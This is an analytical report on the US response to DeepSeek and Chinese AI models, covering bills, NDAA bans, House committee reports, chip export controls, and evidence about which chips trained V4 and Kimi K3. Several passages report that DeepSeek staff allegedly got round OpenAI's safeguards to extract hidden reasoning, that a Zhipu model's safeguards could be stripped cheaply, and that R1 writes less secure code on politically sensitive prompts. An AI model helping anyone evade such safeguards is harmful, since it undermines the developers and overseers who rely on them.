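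In early February, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed a much more modest bill, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Fortune (2025) links the bill to a discovery by the Canadian company Feroot Security, which had found code on DeepSeek's website that could send data to China Mobile. American regulators had barred China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, from the US market in 2019.

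The Associated Press asked other experts to check Feroot's work, and they confirmed that the code was there. According to the AP story in Fortune, neither Feroot nor the other experts saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but they couldn't rule it out for other users. They examined only the website, not the phone app that millions of people had downloaded.

State governors could act without waiting for Congress. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices at the end of January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Introl's *DeepSeek Bans Spread Across Governments as Security Concerns Mount* describes similar bans in Australia, Taiwan and several European countries. Like the federal agencies' emails, the state bans covered only government equipment, so residents could still use the app.

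### Whether R1 was a "Sputnik moment"

On 8 April 2025 a subcommittee of the House science committee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". One witness was Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In his written testimony, Thierer (2025) recalled telling another committee ten months earlier that America was lucky not to have to worry yet about a Chinese "Sputnik moment". He now thought R1 had been one. Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up behind an AI agent called Manus had all released impressive systems within two months of R1's release.

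Thierer added that perhaps nobody should have been surprised, because China had announced its 2030 goal years earlier. He had known about the goal and was still "stunned" by the models. This is only one person's account, but it is a clear case of a Washington specialist changing his mind because of a working product when a published plan had not been enough.

Thierer did not think export controls could contain Chinese AI. He also warned against expensive industrial policy, though the original Sputnik had led the United States to spend heavily on science and education. He wanted Congress to encourage open-source AI, energy production and skilled immigration, and to stop states from passing their own AI laws.

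Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, disliked the Cold War comparison. NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying* quotes her telling a House science subcommittee that such a contest benefits nobody, because people find ways to do things "differently, cheaper, and better". She and Thierer disagreed about the comparison, but both doubted that the United States could win by withholding technology. The day after Thierer testified, the administration restricted the H20.

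### *DeepSeek Unmasked*

The House Select Committee on China published the results of its investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on 16 April. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, presented the report together. *DeepSeek Unmasked* called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security and made four charges, but the evidence for them was of very uneven quality.

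The first charge was that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, and the company's privacy policy supports this. DeepSeek collects chat histories, device details and typing patterns, and stores them on servers in China. Security researchers had also found that the app sent much of its data unencrypted. The evidence about China Mobile was weaker. The committee conceded that the extent of any transmission was "unconfirmed", but still called the website and app a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering.

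The second charge was that DeepSeek secretly censors its answers, as Chinese law requires. The committee cited a test in which the chatbot changed or suppressed 85% of its answers on subjects that the Communist Party considers sensitive. The test came from Promptfoo, an AI-testing company, whose list of 1,156 censored questions implies that it asked about 1,360 in total. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), the committee's press release, broadened this to a claim that more than 85% of all DeepSeek's responses were manipulated, which nobody had tested. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet is very unlikely to encounter the censorship that Promptfoo found.

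The committee described two layers of censorship. Filters on DeepSeek's own service delete answers before users see them, and training also makes the model itself biased. A downloaded copy runs without the filters but still has the biases.

The committee based its third charge, that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models, on what American companies told it. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got round its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data. It also said that R1's reasoning and phrasing sometimes resembled those of its own models. The committee added that DeepSeek staff had used false names, dozens of purchased accounts and a network of international bank channels to avoid detection.

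If OpenAI's account is right, DeepSeek obtained o1's full reasoning even though it was hidden from ordinary users. But the committee kept the letter in its files, so outsiders could not examine the evidence behind it. The committee also called the copying "unlawful" and "stealing", but the only rule it quoted came from OpenAI's terms of use. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, but not necessarily a crime.

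The fourth charge was that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that American companies could not sell to China without a licence. The committee took its numbers from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek had access to 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The H20s, half of the total, had needed a licence for only a week when the committee published its report. The estimate therefore does not show that DeepSeek got most of its chips illegally, though it would be hard to explain how DeepSeek could have got the H100s legally.

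### What the committee asked for

The committee's recommendations included extending controls to the H20, which the administration had just done. It also wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, rewards for people who report violations, and closer scrutiny of exports to places such as Singapore. It asked the government to prepare for Chinese progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work.

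Four other recommendations closely resemble measures that Congress later took up:

- a ban on federal purchases and use of Chinese AI models
- technology in exported chips that would let officials verify their location
- limits on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips
- wider controls on chipmaking equipment, with help from Japan and the Netherlands

On the same day, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Nvidia for its communications with DeepSeek. They also wanted a list of customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, according to the Bloomberg story in Claims Journal (2025). They gave the company until 30 April to respond. Nvidia replied publicly that it followed the government's instructions "to the letter", and that products billed to Singapore went to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not China.

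When the administration promised to license the H20 again that July, members of both parties objected, but it went ahead. Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick on 18 July that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese companies were mass-producing (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). Krishnamoorthi and another senior House Democrat sent a letter on 27 July, and five Democratic senators, including Schumer and Warren, sent another the next day. Hawley called the decision "not my favorite thing" (Export Compliance Daily, *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China*, 2025).

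### The DeepSeek ban that became law

Congress first legislated against DeepSeek by name in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Congress passes an NDAA every year to authorise military programmes, and members add measures to it that might not pass alone.

Section 1532 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (text in AGORA) gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and devices. The section covers any AI from DeepSeek, its parent High-Flyer, or companies in which High-Flyer owns at least 20%, so it applies to copies of R1 on American machines as well as to DeepSeek's app. Contractors may not use this AI in work for the Pentagon. The defence secretary can allow exceptions for research, testing, counter-terrorism and essential missions.

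The section is less strict with other Chinese developers than with DeepSeek. It only tells the defence secretary to consider excluding AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea if they pose a security risk, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section as prohibiting them too. Section 6604 separately requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems.

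The law firm Freshfields points out that Congress had used the same method against Huawei in the 2019 NDAA. Removing DeepSeek was much easier because the Pentagon had already blocked its website.

Congress kept the ban on free Chinese software but dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have limited valuable American chip exports, from the same legislation. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, recounts that Nvidia lobbied for the act's removal with White House support. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the act, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign.

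The Pentagon's 30 days ran out on 17 January 2026, two days after the Commerce Department's H200 rule took effect.

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had proposed a broader ban in June 2025. Their No Adversarial AI Act would require the government to keep a list of AI systems made in China and other hostile countries, and bar federal agencies from using those systems in most circumstances. The Department of Homeland Security's 2026 order used an existing law to impose a similar restriction on civilian agencies, but only for DeepSeek.

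### What Nvidia's documents showed

In a letter to Lutnick on 28 January 2026, Moolenaar quoted company records from the committee's inquiry into Nvidia. According to those records, Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek fit its algorithms and software to Nvidia chips, and Nvidia staff then noted how little H800 time V3 had needed. Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a product that its business customers could easily install.

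In a letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) concluded that Nvidia's support had let DeepSeek get near-frontier performance from restricted chips. The records quoted in the letter show that Nvidia helped, but not how much difference it made. DeepSeek had already published the figure for chip time, and Nvidia's staff had good reason to claim some credit for a customer's success.

Moolenaar acknowledged that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary commercial laboratory and was on no American blacklist, and he did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law by helping it. He argued that since Nvidia hadn't been able to tell that Chinese military institutions would later use DeepSeek's models, no exporter could honestly promise that H200 chips would stay out of military hands. He wanted the Commerce Department to enforce its new H200 rule strictly, even if that meant no sales to China.

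This argument treats using a published model as if it were using the chips. China's army can download R1 without using DeepSeek's computers, just as an American company can. Holding chip buyers responsible for everyone who runs their open models would exclude almost every Chinese developer that publishes its weights. That is a much wider restriction than barring the military from a buyer's servers, though Moolenaar may have wanted it.

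The letter also cited a test by the security company CrowdStrike, which ran R1 on its own machine. Prompts that mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive made R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with serious security flaws. CrowdStrike could not determine why. Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to propose rules on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States.

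### The chip bills and the Nvidia scandal

By 2026 members of both parties were promoting four bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, which Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) summarises. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act would make companies track where those chips go. The Remote Access Security Act would help officials stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking machines for China.

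On 14 July 2026, reports emerged that three of the bills would go into the Senate's NDAA for fiscal year 2027. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes this as Congress trying to tighten restrictions while the administration was loosening them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 two days after those reports, so that model can't have prompted the move. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier scandal over diverted chips involving the server maker Super Micro had led Banks and Warren to demand a halt to some Nvidia exports.

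The bills were far from certain to become law. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the NDAA, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

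American authorities investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, had helped China obtain restricted chips.

On the day he resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was moving towards a consensus on limiting chip exports to China. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes demands from both parties for investigations. Moolenaar said the affair "shines a whole new light" on Huang's opposition to export controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in the controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Three days later, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export control law to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for China.

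Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle in Congress. He first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had by then agreed to add three of the bills to the NDAA.

Most of the work on these bills came before the scandal, but the scandal made them harder to oppose. A lawmaker who in September had accepted Huang's case for selling chips to China had to defend that position in November, when colleagues were asking whether Chinese intelligence had influenced him. The scandal explains the sudden change far better than any new model release would.

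### What the chip bills would change

Under the negotiated text that Faisal describes, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the generation after the H200. The administration's January rule had not permitted sales of chips that powerful, so the ban would mainly stop the president from allowing them. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. Negotiators also added language on remote access to chips abroad, the subject of the fourth bill.

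The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would require safeguards against smuggling within a year of becoming law. Companies could comply in several ways, including periodic inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, quotes this version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) and objects that regular inspections give a smuggler time to move the evidence. The criticism seems fair for buyers who know when inspectors are coming, but the Commerce Department could still require surprise visits or automatic location checks.

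The MATCH Act could cost foreign companies more than American ones. It would restrict sales and servicing of machines from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and give their governments 150 days to align their rules. ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

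Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, but it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. If the three bills pass, they will cost much more than any response to Chinese AI that Congress enacted in the year after R1. As of early December 2026, the final NDAA had not passed.

### The November 2026 report on Chinese models

The Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee began a joint investigation in April 2026 and published their report on 20 November. Most of Washington was following the Nvidia scandal at the time, but the report was much more concerned with what Chinese models could do. The committees had questioned three American companies about their use of Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

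They found that American businesses were widely using Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. No American open-weight model offered comparable performance at the same price. A company can rename a model or build it into another product, so nobody knew exactly how many Chinese models were in use.

The chairmen compared this with Huawei. A House committee warned about its equipment in 2012, but small American telecoms companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is a useful warning about delay but a weaker guide to cost, because replacing a model can take months of work, as the committees noted, but doesn't require removing equipment from phone masts.

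The committees' evidence of danger was more concrete than in 2025. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking, and the model's safeguards could be removed for a few thousand dollars. The committees also pointed to break-ins at several large South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

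In 2025 the Select Committee complained mostly about DeepSeek's conduct, such as where it sent data and how it got its chips. The 2026 investigation was largely about how capable Chinese models were and how businesses chose them because they worked well. The committees' first recommendation was to build an American alternative. The committees also wanted the government to find out where Chinese models were running, share more information about threats, punish the illicit copying of American models and set lasting rules with allies. Congress has yet to vote on paying for these proposals.

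### Where the measures stood in early December 2026

| Measure | Main effect | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act | Would ban AI trade with China and some investment | Introduced January 2025; in committee that April |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Would ban DeepSeek on federal devices | Introduced February 2025 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Would list AI from hostile countries and bar most federal use | Introduced June 2025 |
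| Remote Access Security Act | Would restrict Chinese firms' use of Nvidia chips abroad | Not law; similar language added to the AI Overwatch Act |
| AI Overwatch Act | Would ban Blackwell sales for 18 months and let Congress block other licences | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2027 NDAA |
| Chip Security Act | Would require safeguards against chip smuggling | Passed a House committee in March 2026; leaders agreed to add it to the 2027 NDAA |
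| MATCH Act | Would restrict foreign chipmaking equipment and servicing | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2027 NDAA |
| 2027 NDAA | Would authorise defence programmes and carry the chip bills | House passed its version; final text not yet passed |
| 2026 NDAA, section 1532 | Bans DeepSeek and High-Flyer AI from Pentagon systems and contract work | Enacted 18 December 2025 |
| 2026 NDAA, section 6604 | Requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems | Enacted 18 December 2025 |

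## Whether DeepSeek showed that chip export controls fail

Within days of the market crash, people cited R1 as proof that American chip controls had failed, that they had backfired, that nobody had enforced them properly yet, or that the country needed them more than ever. They all relied on the same few facts about one company. They disagreed partly about what the controls were for and partly about which chips Chinese companies had, on which there is much better evidence now than in early 2025.

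### What it would mean for the controls to work

An official who says the controls work might mean that they stop Chinese companies from building models near the frontier. The official might instead mean that they delay those models, make them more expensive, or limit how many users the companies can serve.

One near-frontier Chinese model is enough to refute the claim that the controls stop such models. Delay is harder to judge because it is a comparison:

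delay caused by controls = lag with controls − lag without them

Testers can estimate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones under export controls, but nobody can observe what the lag would have been without the controls, because no Chinese company has been free to buy the best American chips since 2022. If DeepSeek was eight months behind in January 2025, the controls may have caused all, some or none of that lag.

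The same comparison is missing for cost. R1's low published cost doesn't settle whether the controls failed, because it leaves out whatever DeepSeek spent on finding chips and working around their limits.

A model's release is weakest as evidence of how widely the company can run it. Serving customers requires chips long after training ends, so a company can publish an excellent model without having enough chips to serve it.

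### The argument that the controls failed

The simplest argument that the controls failed is that the United States restricted chips to keep Chinese companies from building models close to the best American ones, and DeepSeek built such a model while the restrictions were in force. Atalan's commentary for CSIS began with this argument, describing R1 as contrary to what the controls were supposed to achieve.

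The second premise is hard to dispute now that outsiders have tested R1. The first is weaker. Dario Amodei challenged it the week of the crash in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that he didn't believe anyone had designed the controls to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. In his view, a billion dollars' worth of chips is easy to hide but a hundred billion dollars' worth is not, so the controls matter at a scale far above V3's 2,048 chips.

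Amodei's company, Anthropic, stands to gain if Chinese rivals can't get chips. He had argued for stricter controls before R1 came out, so he did not invent the position to explain R1 away. His account of what the controls were for is still convenient, since it turns an embarrassing result into an expected one. But he has a good point about the H800. The rules let Nvidia sell that chip in China without a licence, so they could hardly stop a Chinese company from training a model on it.

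R1 therefore disproves the most ambitious claim made for the export controls, that the version in force up to January 2025 would keep Chinese companies away from the frontier. Its release does not show whether the model would have come sooner, cost less or reached more users without the controls.

### The argument that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. That conclusion needs four premises:

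1. The controls left DeepSeek short of computing power.
2. The shortage pushed its engineers to find more efficient methods.
3. Engineers with plenty of chips would not have found those methods as soon.
4. China gains more from the methods than it loses from having fewer chips.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft among its donors and states that they do not influence its findings.

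The second premise has some support. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the H800's slow connections, which they would have had less reason to do with unrestricted chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift across Chinese research. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more emphasis on compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them without retraining every parameter.

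The same team counted how often developers copied open-source language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around major American policy announcements. Copying of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for projects associated with the United States. The difference is real but small, since the Chinese figure amounts to one extra copy of each project every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues present these results as associations, and open models were also spreading quickly in those years for other reasons.

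Amodei rejected the first and third premises. He thought DeepSeek did not have much less computing power than American labs, and he described efficiency gains as routine. He said every frontier company regularly finds small improvements that have the same effect as about 1.2 times as much computing power, sometimes finds one that matches twice as much, and once in a while finds one that matches ten times as much. Anthropic, which no export control had forced to economise, released Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15 months after OpenAI's GPT-4, at about a tenth of the price and with better scores on almost every test.

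The fourth premise depends on how efficiency and chips combine. As a rough approximation:

effective computing = number of chips × efficiency

Suppose American companies have 100,000 chips and Chinese companies have 10,000 of the same kind. If both become four times as efficient, they have the equivalent of 400,000 and 40,000 of the original chips, and the American advantage is still tenfold. If only the Chinese companies improve, the advantage shrinks to 100,000 against 40,000, or two and a half times. The controls would backfire only if Chinese companies kept their better methods to themselves. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too.

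A constant advantage is not enough, however, if Washington wants to keep China from acquiring a particular ability. Suppose training a model that can plan serious cyberattacks takes the equivalent of 30,000 of the original chips. At first only the American companies can do it. After the fourfold improvement both sides can, even though the Americans are as far ahead as before. Efficiency gains from any source can defeat the controls in this sense, and they would have happened without the controls too, though perhaps more slowly.

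Chip scarcity probably changed what Chinese engineers worked on, but there is no good evidence that it left China better off than having the chips would have.

### What chips DeepSeek had in early 2025

DeepSeek's papers list the chips used for particular training runs, including 2,048 H800s for V3, but not the total number the company had. V3's training run is weak evidence of that total. At 2.8 million chip-hours, it would have taken about 57 days on 2,048 chips. A company with 50,000 such chips could in principle have finished in under two and a half days, or used the other 48,000 for something else.

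SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Amodei used this estimate to argue that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from an American lab's. He put the chips' cost at around $1 billion and guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many. The House Select Committee alleged that DeepSeek held 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which also adds up to 50,000. Its numbers came from SemiAnalysis too, so they don't independently confirm the figure Amodei used.

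The total also overstates DeepSeek's capacity to train models. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing speed, so 50,000 chips in those proportions would have had the computing speed of roughly 24,500 H100s.

Nvidia's assurance that DeepSeek had complied with the controls is weak evidence, because Nvidia wanted to sell more chips in China and would have found it hard to say otherwise. Amodei concluded that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled in, but he said the report that it had them might be wrong.

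Liang Wenfeng has since indicated that chips are a constraint. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority, and that Huawei had yet to start delivering the chips for it. That priority would make little business sense if DeepSeek had plenty of Nvidia chips. But Beijing also wants companies to buy Chinese chips, so Liang had a reason to state that priority even without a shortage.

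| Claim about DeepSeek's chips | Where it comes from | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| V3 used 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek's paper | Company statement that fits the model's size |
| DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips | SemiAnalysis | Outside estimate |
| These included 10,000 H100s | SemiAnalysis, repeated by the Select Committee | Outside estimate; would imply illegal exports |
| V4 started on Blackwell chips | Analysis of the published weights in November 2026 | Strong technical evidence, which doesn't show where the chips were |
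| DeepSeek smuggled in dismantled servers' chips for a new model | Press report of December 2025 | Unconfirmed; Nvidia called it far-fetched |

### Whether the controls were too recent or too leaky to judge

Defenders of the controls gave two separate explanations for R1. One was that the controls were too recent. Nvidia probably shipped DeepSeek's H800s before the October 2023 rule stopped unlicensed sales, and chips last for years, so a model trained in late 2024 reflected the looser rules of two years earlier. The other was that Chinese companies could still get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

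These two defenses of the controls make opposite predictions. If timing was the problem, Chinese companies should have fallen further behind as their H800s aged. If leaks were the problem, they should have kept up, using newer American chips to build their models. By late 2026, three years after the H800 rule, they had kept up and had used newer American chips, as the leak explanation predicts.

Blaming leaks for DeepSeek's progress is a stronger defense of export controls in principle than of the policy Washington had. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a buyer in a third country passes it on, and prevent a restricted company from renting the same computing power or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Brookings had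 already identified the black market and remote access as weaknesses in January 2025.

Defenders of the controls also risk blaming every Chinese success on the latest gap in them. They can avoid this by naming the gap first and predicting what should happen once officials close it. A rule on rented chips that took effect in November 2026 allows such a test, but it is too soon to know the result.

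### Amodei's case that the controls mattered more

Amodei argued that R1 made the controls more important. He first claimed that V3's low cost was roughly on trend, since costs were already falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than American models developed a year earlier, and thought this difference accounted for another factor of two in cost. A model like V3 could therefore cost about an eighth as much to train as those models and still be on trend. He described V3 as performing close to American models seven to ten months older and costing a good deal less.

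Outsiders can't check this comparison properly, because Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, V3's published cost was a little over five times lower, which fits his account. At $90 million, the ratio would be 16, well off the trend.

His next premise was that companies use savings from efficiency to build better models rather than to buy fewer chips. In his invented example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. If each tenfold increase in spending adds another 20 points, greater efficiency raises everyone's scores, and whoever has more chips stays ahead. Nvidia's later sales support this premise.

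Finally, he expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought American companies would have the chips by then, and that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them too. The controls would therefore determine whether the United States alone or both countries had such systems.

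The lag that a shortage of chips should cause follows from the same reasoning:

lag in years = log(computing ratio) / log(yearly growth in effective computing)

If one side has a tenth as many chips as the other and efficiency improves fourfold a year, it is about 20 months behind. If both sides also quadruple their chips every year, effective computing grows sixteenfold a year and the lag drops to 10 months, although the disadvantage is still tenfold. A short lag therefore doesn't prove that the controls have little effect on computing power, because it may just reflect rapid progress on both sides.

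One of Amodei's predictions has not held up. He thought several companies could make good reasoning models in January 2025 only because the technique was new and still cheap, and he expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as spending grew. By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax all had strong reasoning models.

His worry about millions of chips has proved more accurate, but it was already coming true under the controls he was defending. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies would have access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in overseas data centres at the end of 2026, and 2.8 million a year later. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports this projection and an estimate by Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, that overseas centres supply roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing. Together,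 the 2026 projection and Wang's estimate imply a total equivalent to more than three million H100s.

That total is rough, because it combines two firms' estimates, and no single Chinese company controls all of those chips. But it does show a gap in Amodei's essay, which discussed how hard it would be to hide or smuggle a million chips. A company that rents them in Malaysia doesn't need to do either. His conclusion also assumes that nobody steals the most powerful models from the American companies that build them.

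### The chips behind V4 and Kimi K3

In early 2025, outsiders could not reliably tell from a finished model which chips its developer had used. That changed on 12 November 2026, when Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by Will DePue. According to PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), DePue used to work at OpenAI, which competes with the companies concerned, but anyone can download the same weights and check the work.

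The method relies on traces of a model's initial weights that remain after training. Before training, software fills the weights with numbers that look random but are determined by a starting number called a seed. On a graphics chip, the numbers also depend on how many processor cores share the job. DePue recovered the traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and core layout for the ones that reproduced them.

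In a search that large, some combinations will match by luck. Unemployment Labs calculates that the best match produced by luck should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary variation. For each of the six models that matched Blackwell chips, the strongest match was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had said which hardware they used.

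DeepSeek's V3 matched the Hopper generation of chips. Both versions of V4, released in April 2026, matched the newer Blackwell generation. American companies may not ship Blackwell chips to China without a licence, and nobody has reported such a licence. Moonshot's models switched from matching Hopper with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 to matching Blackwell with Kimi K3 in July. Recent models from MiniMax and Ant Group also matched Blackwell, but the newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent still matched Hopper.

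The result for V3 is consistent with DeepSeek's account but doesn't prove it, because the H800, H100 and H200 leave the same trace. DePue estimated from V3's size and training data that it needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported.

The same method gives an estimate for V4 Pro of 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips running for two to three months, though the plausible range is 750 to 6,000 chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 49 billion active parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens, so training it took about three times as much computation as training V3. Kimi K3 needed an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 chips. At about $70,000 per installed chip, the largest of these clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million.

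These findings show what hardware created the initial weights, and it would be strange to switch chips for the training itself. They don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, explains in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that the controls covered where a company shipped a chip, not who used it. A company in Shenzhen could log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia without anyone breaking the rules.

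The evidence that chips were smuggled is weaker than the evidence that Chinese companies had access to them. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that were dismantled abroad and brought into China. V4 would have needed about that many. Nvidia said that the claim "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence for it, and DeepSeek did not comment. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, which may not have involved smuggling.

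American investigations of Megaspeed and the Super Micro diversions concern chip sales more generally and don't establish how DeepSeek got its chips. As late as 29 November 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

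DeepSeek's reliance on Blackwell also counts against the idea that the controls had already pushed China into making good enough chips of its own. Brookings had called that outcome inevitable. Chinese companies have made progress, mostly with the work that follows a model's main training run. A team that included Huawei carried out V4 Pro's post-training, or tuning, on at least 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The technical paper on this work is *SLAI T-Rex* (2026).

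Epoch AI (2026) studied 1,604 Chinese job advertisements and concluded that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely use them for the main training of large ones. One exception is LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan says it trained entirely on specialised AI chips. DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model's weights.

### How far behind Chinese models are

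Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones vary with the tests used, but most are well under a year. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. On the same index, it puts the best open-weight models of 2026, regardless of country, four months behind the best closed ones.

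*DeepSeek-V4*, the company's own paper, puts V4 Pro three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, although the model's published scores, taken at face value, suggested a gap of about two months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026).

| Who estimated it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | DeepSeek V3 and American models, January 2025 | 7–10 months |
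| Goodrich | Chinese and American companies, February 2025 | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro and the best closed models, reasoning only | 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |

Kimi K3 may have come closer than V4. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose and ran itself, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third overall. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. Taboga mentions speculation that American companies hold back finished models to release at such times,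 but finds no public evidence for it. If they do, tests of released models understate the Chinese lag.

Amodei's estimate of how far V3 trailed American models is nearly the same as CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro, made fifteen months later. Chinese companies therefore neither caught up nor fell much further behind. Both the people who said the controls had failed and those who expected them to become more effective were wrong about 2025 and most of 2026.

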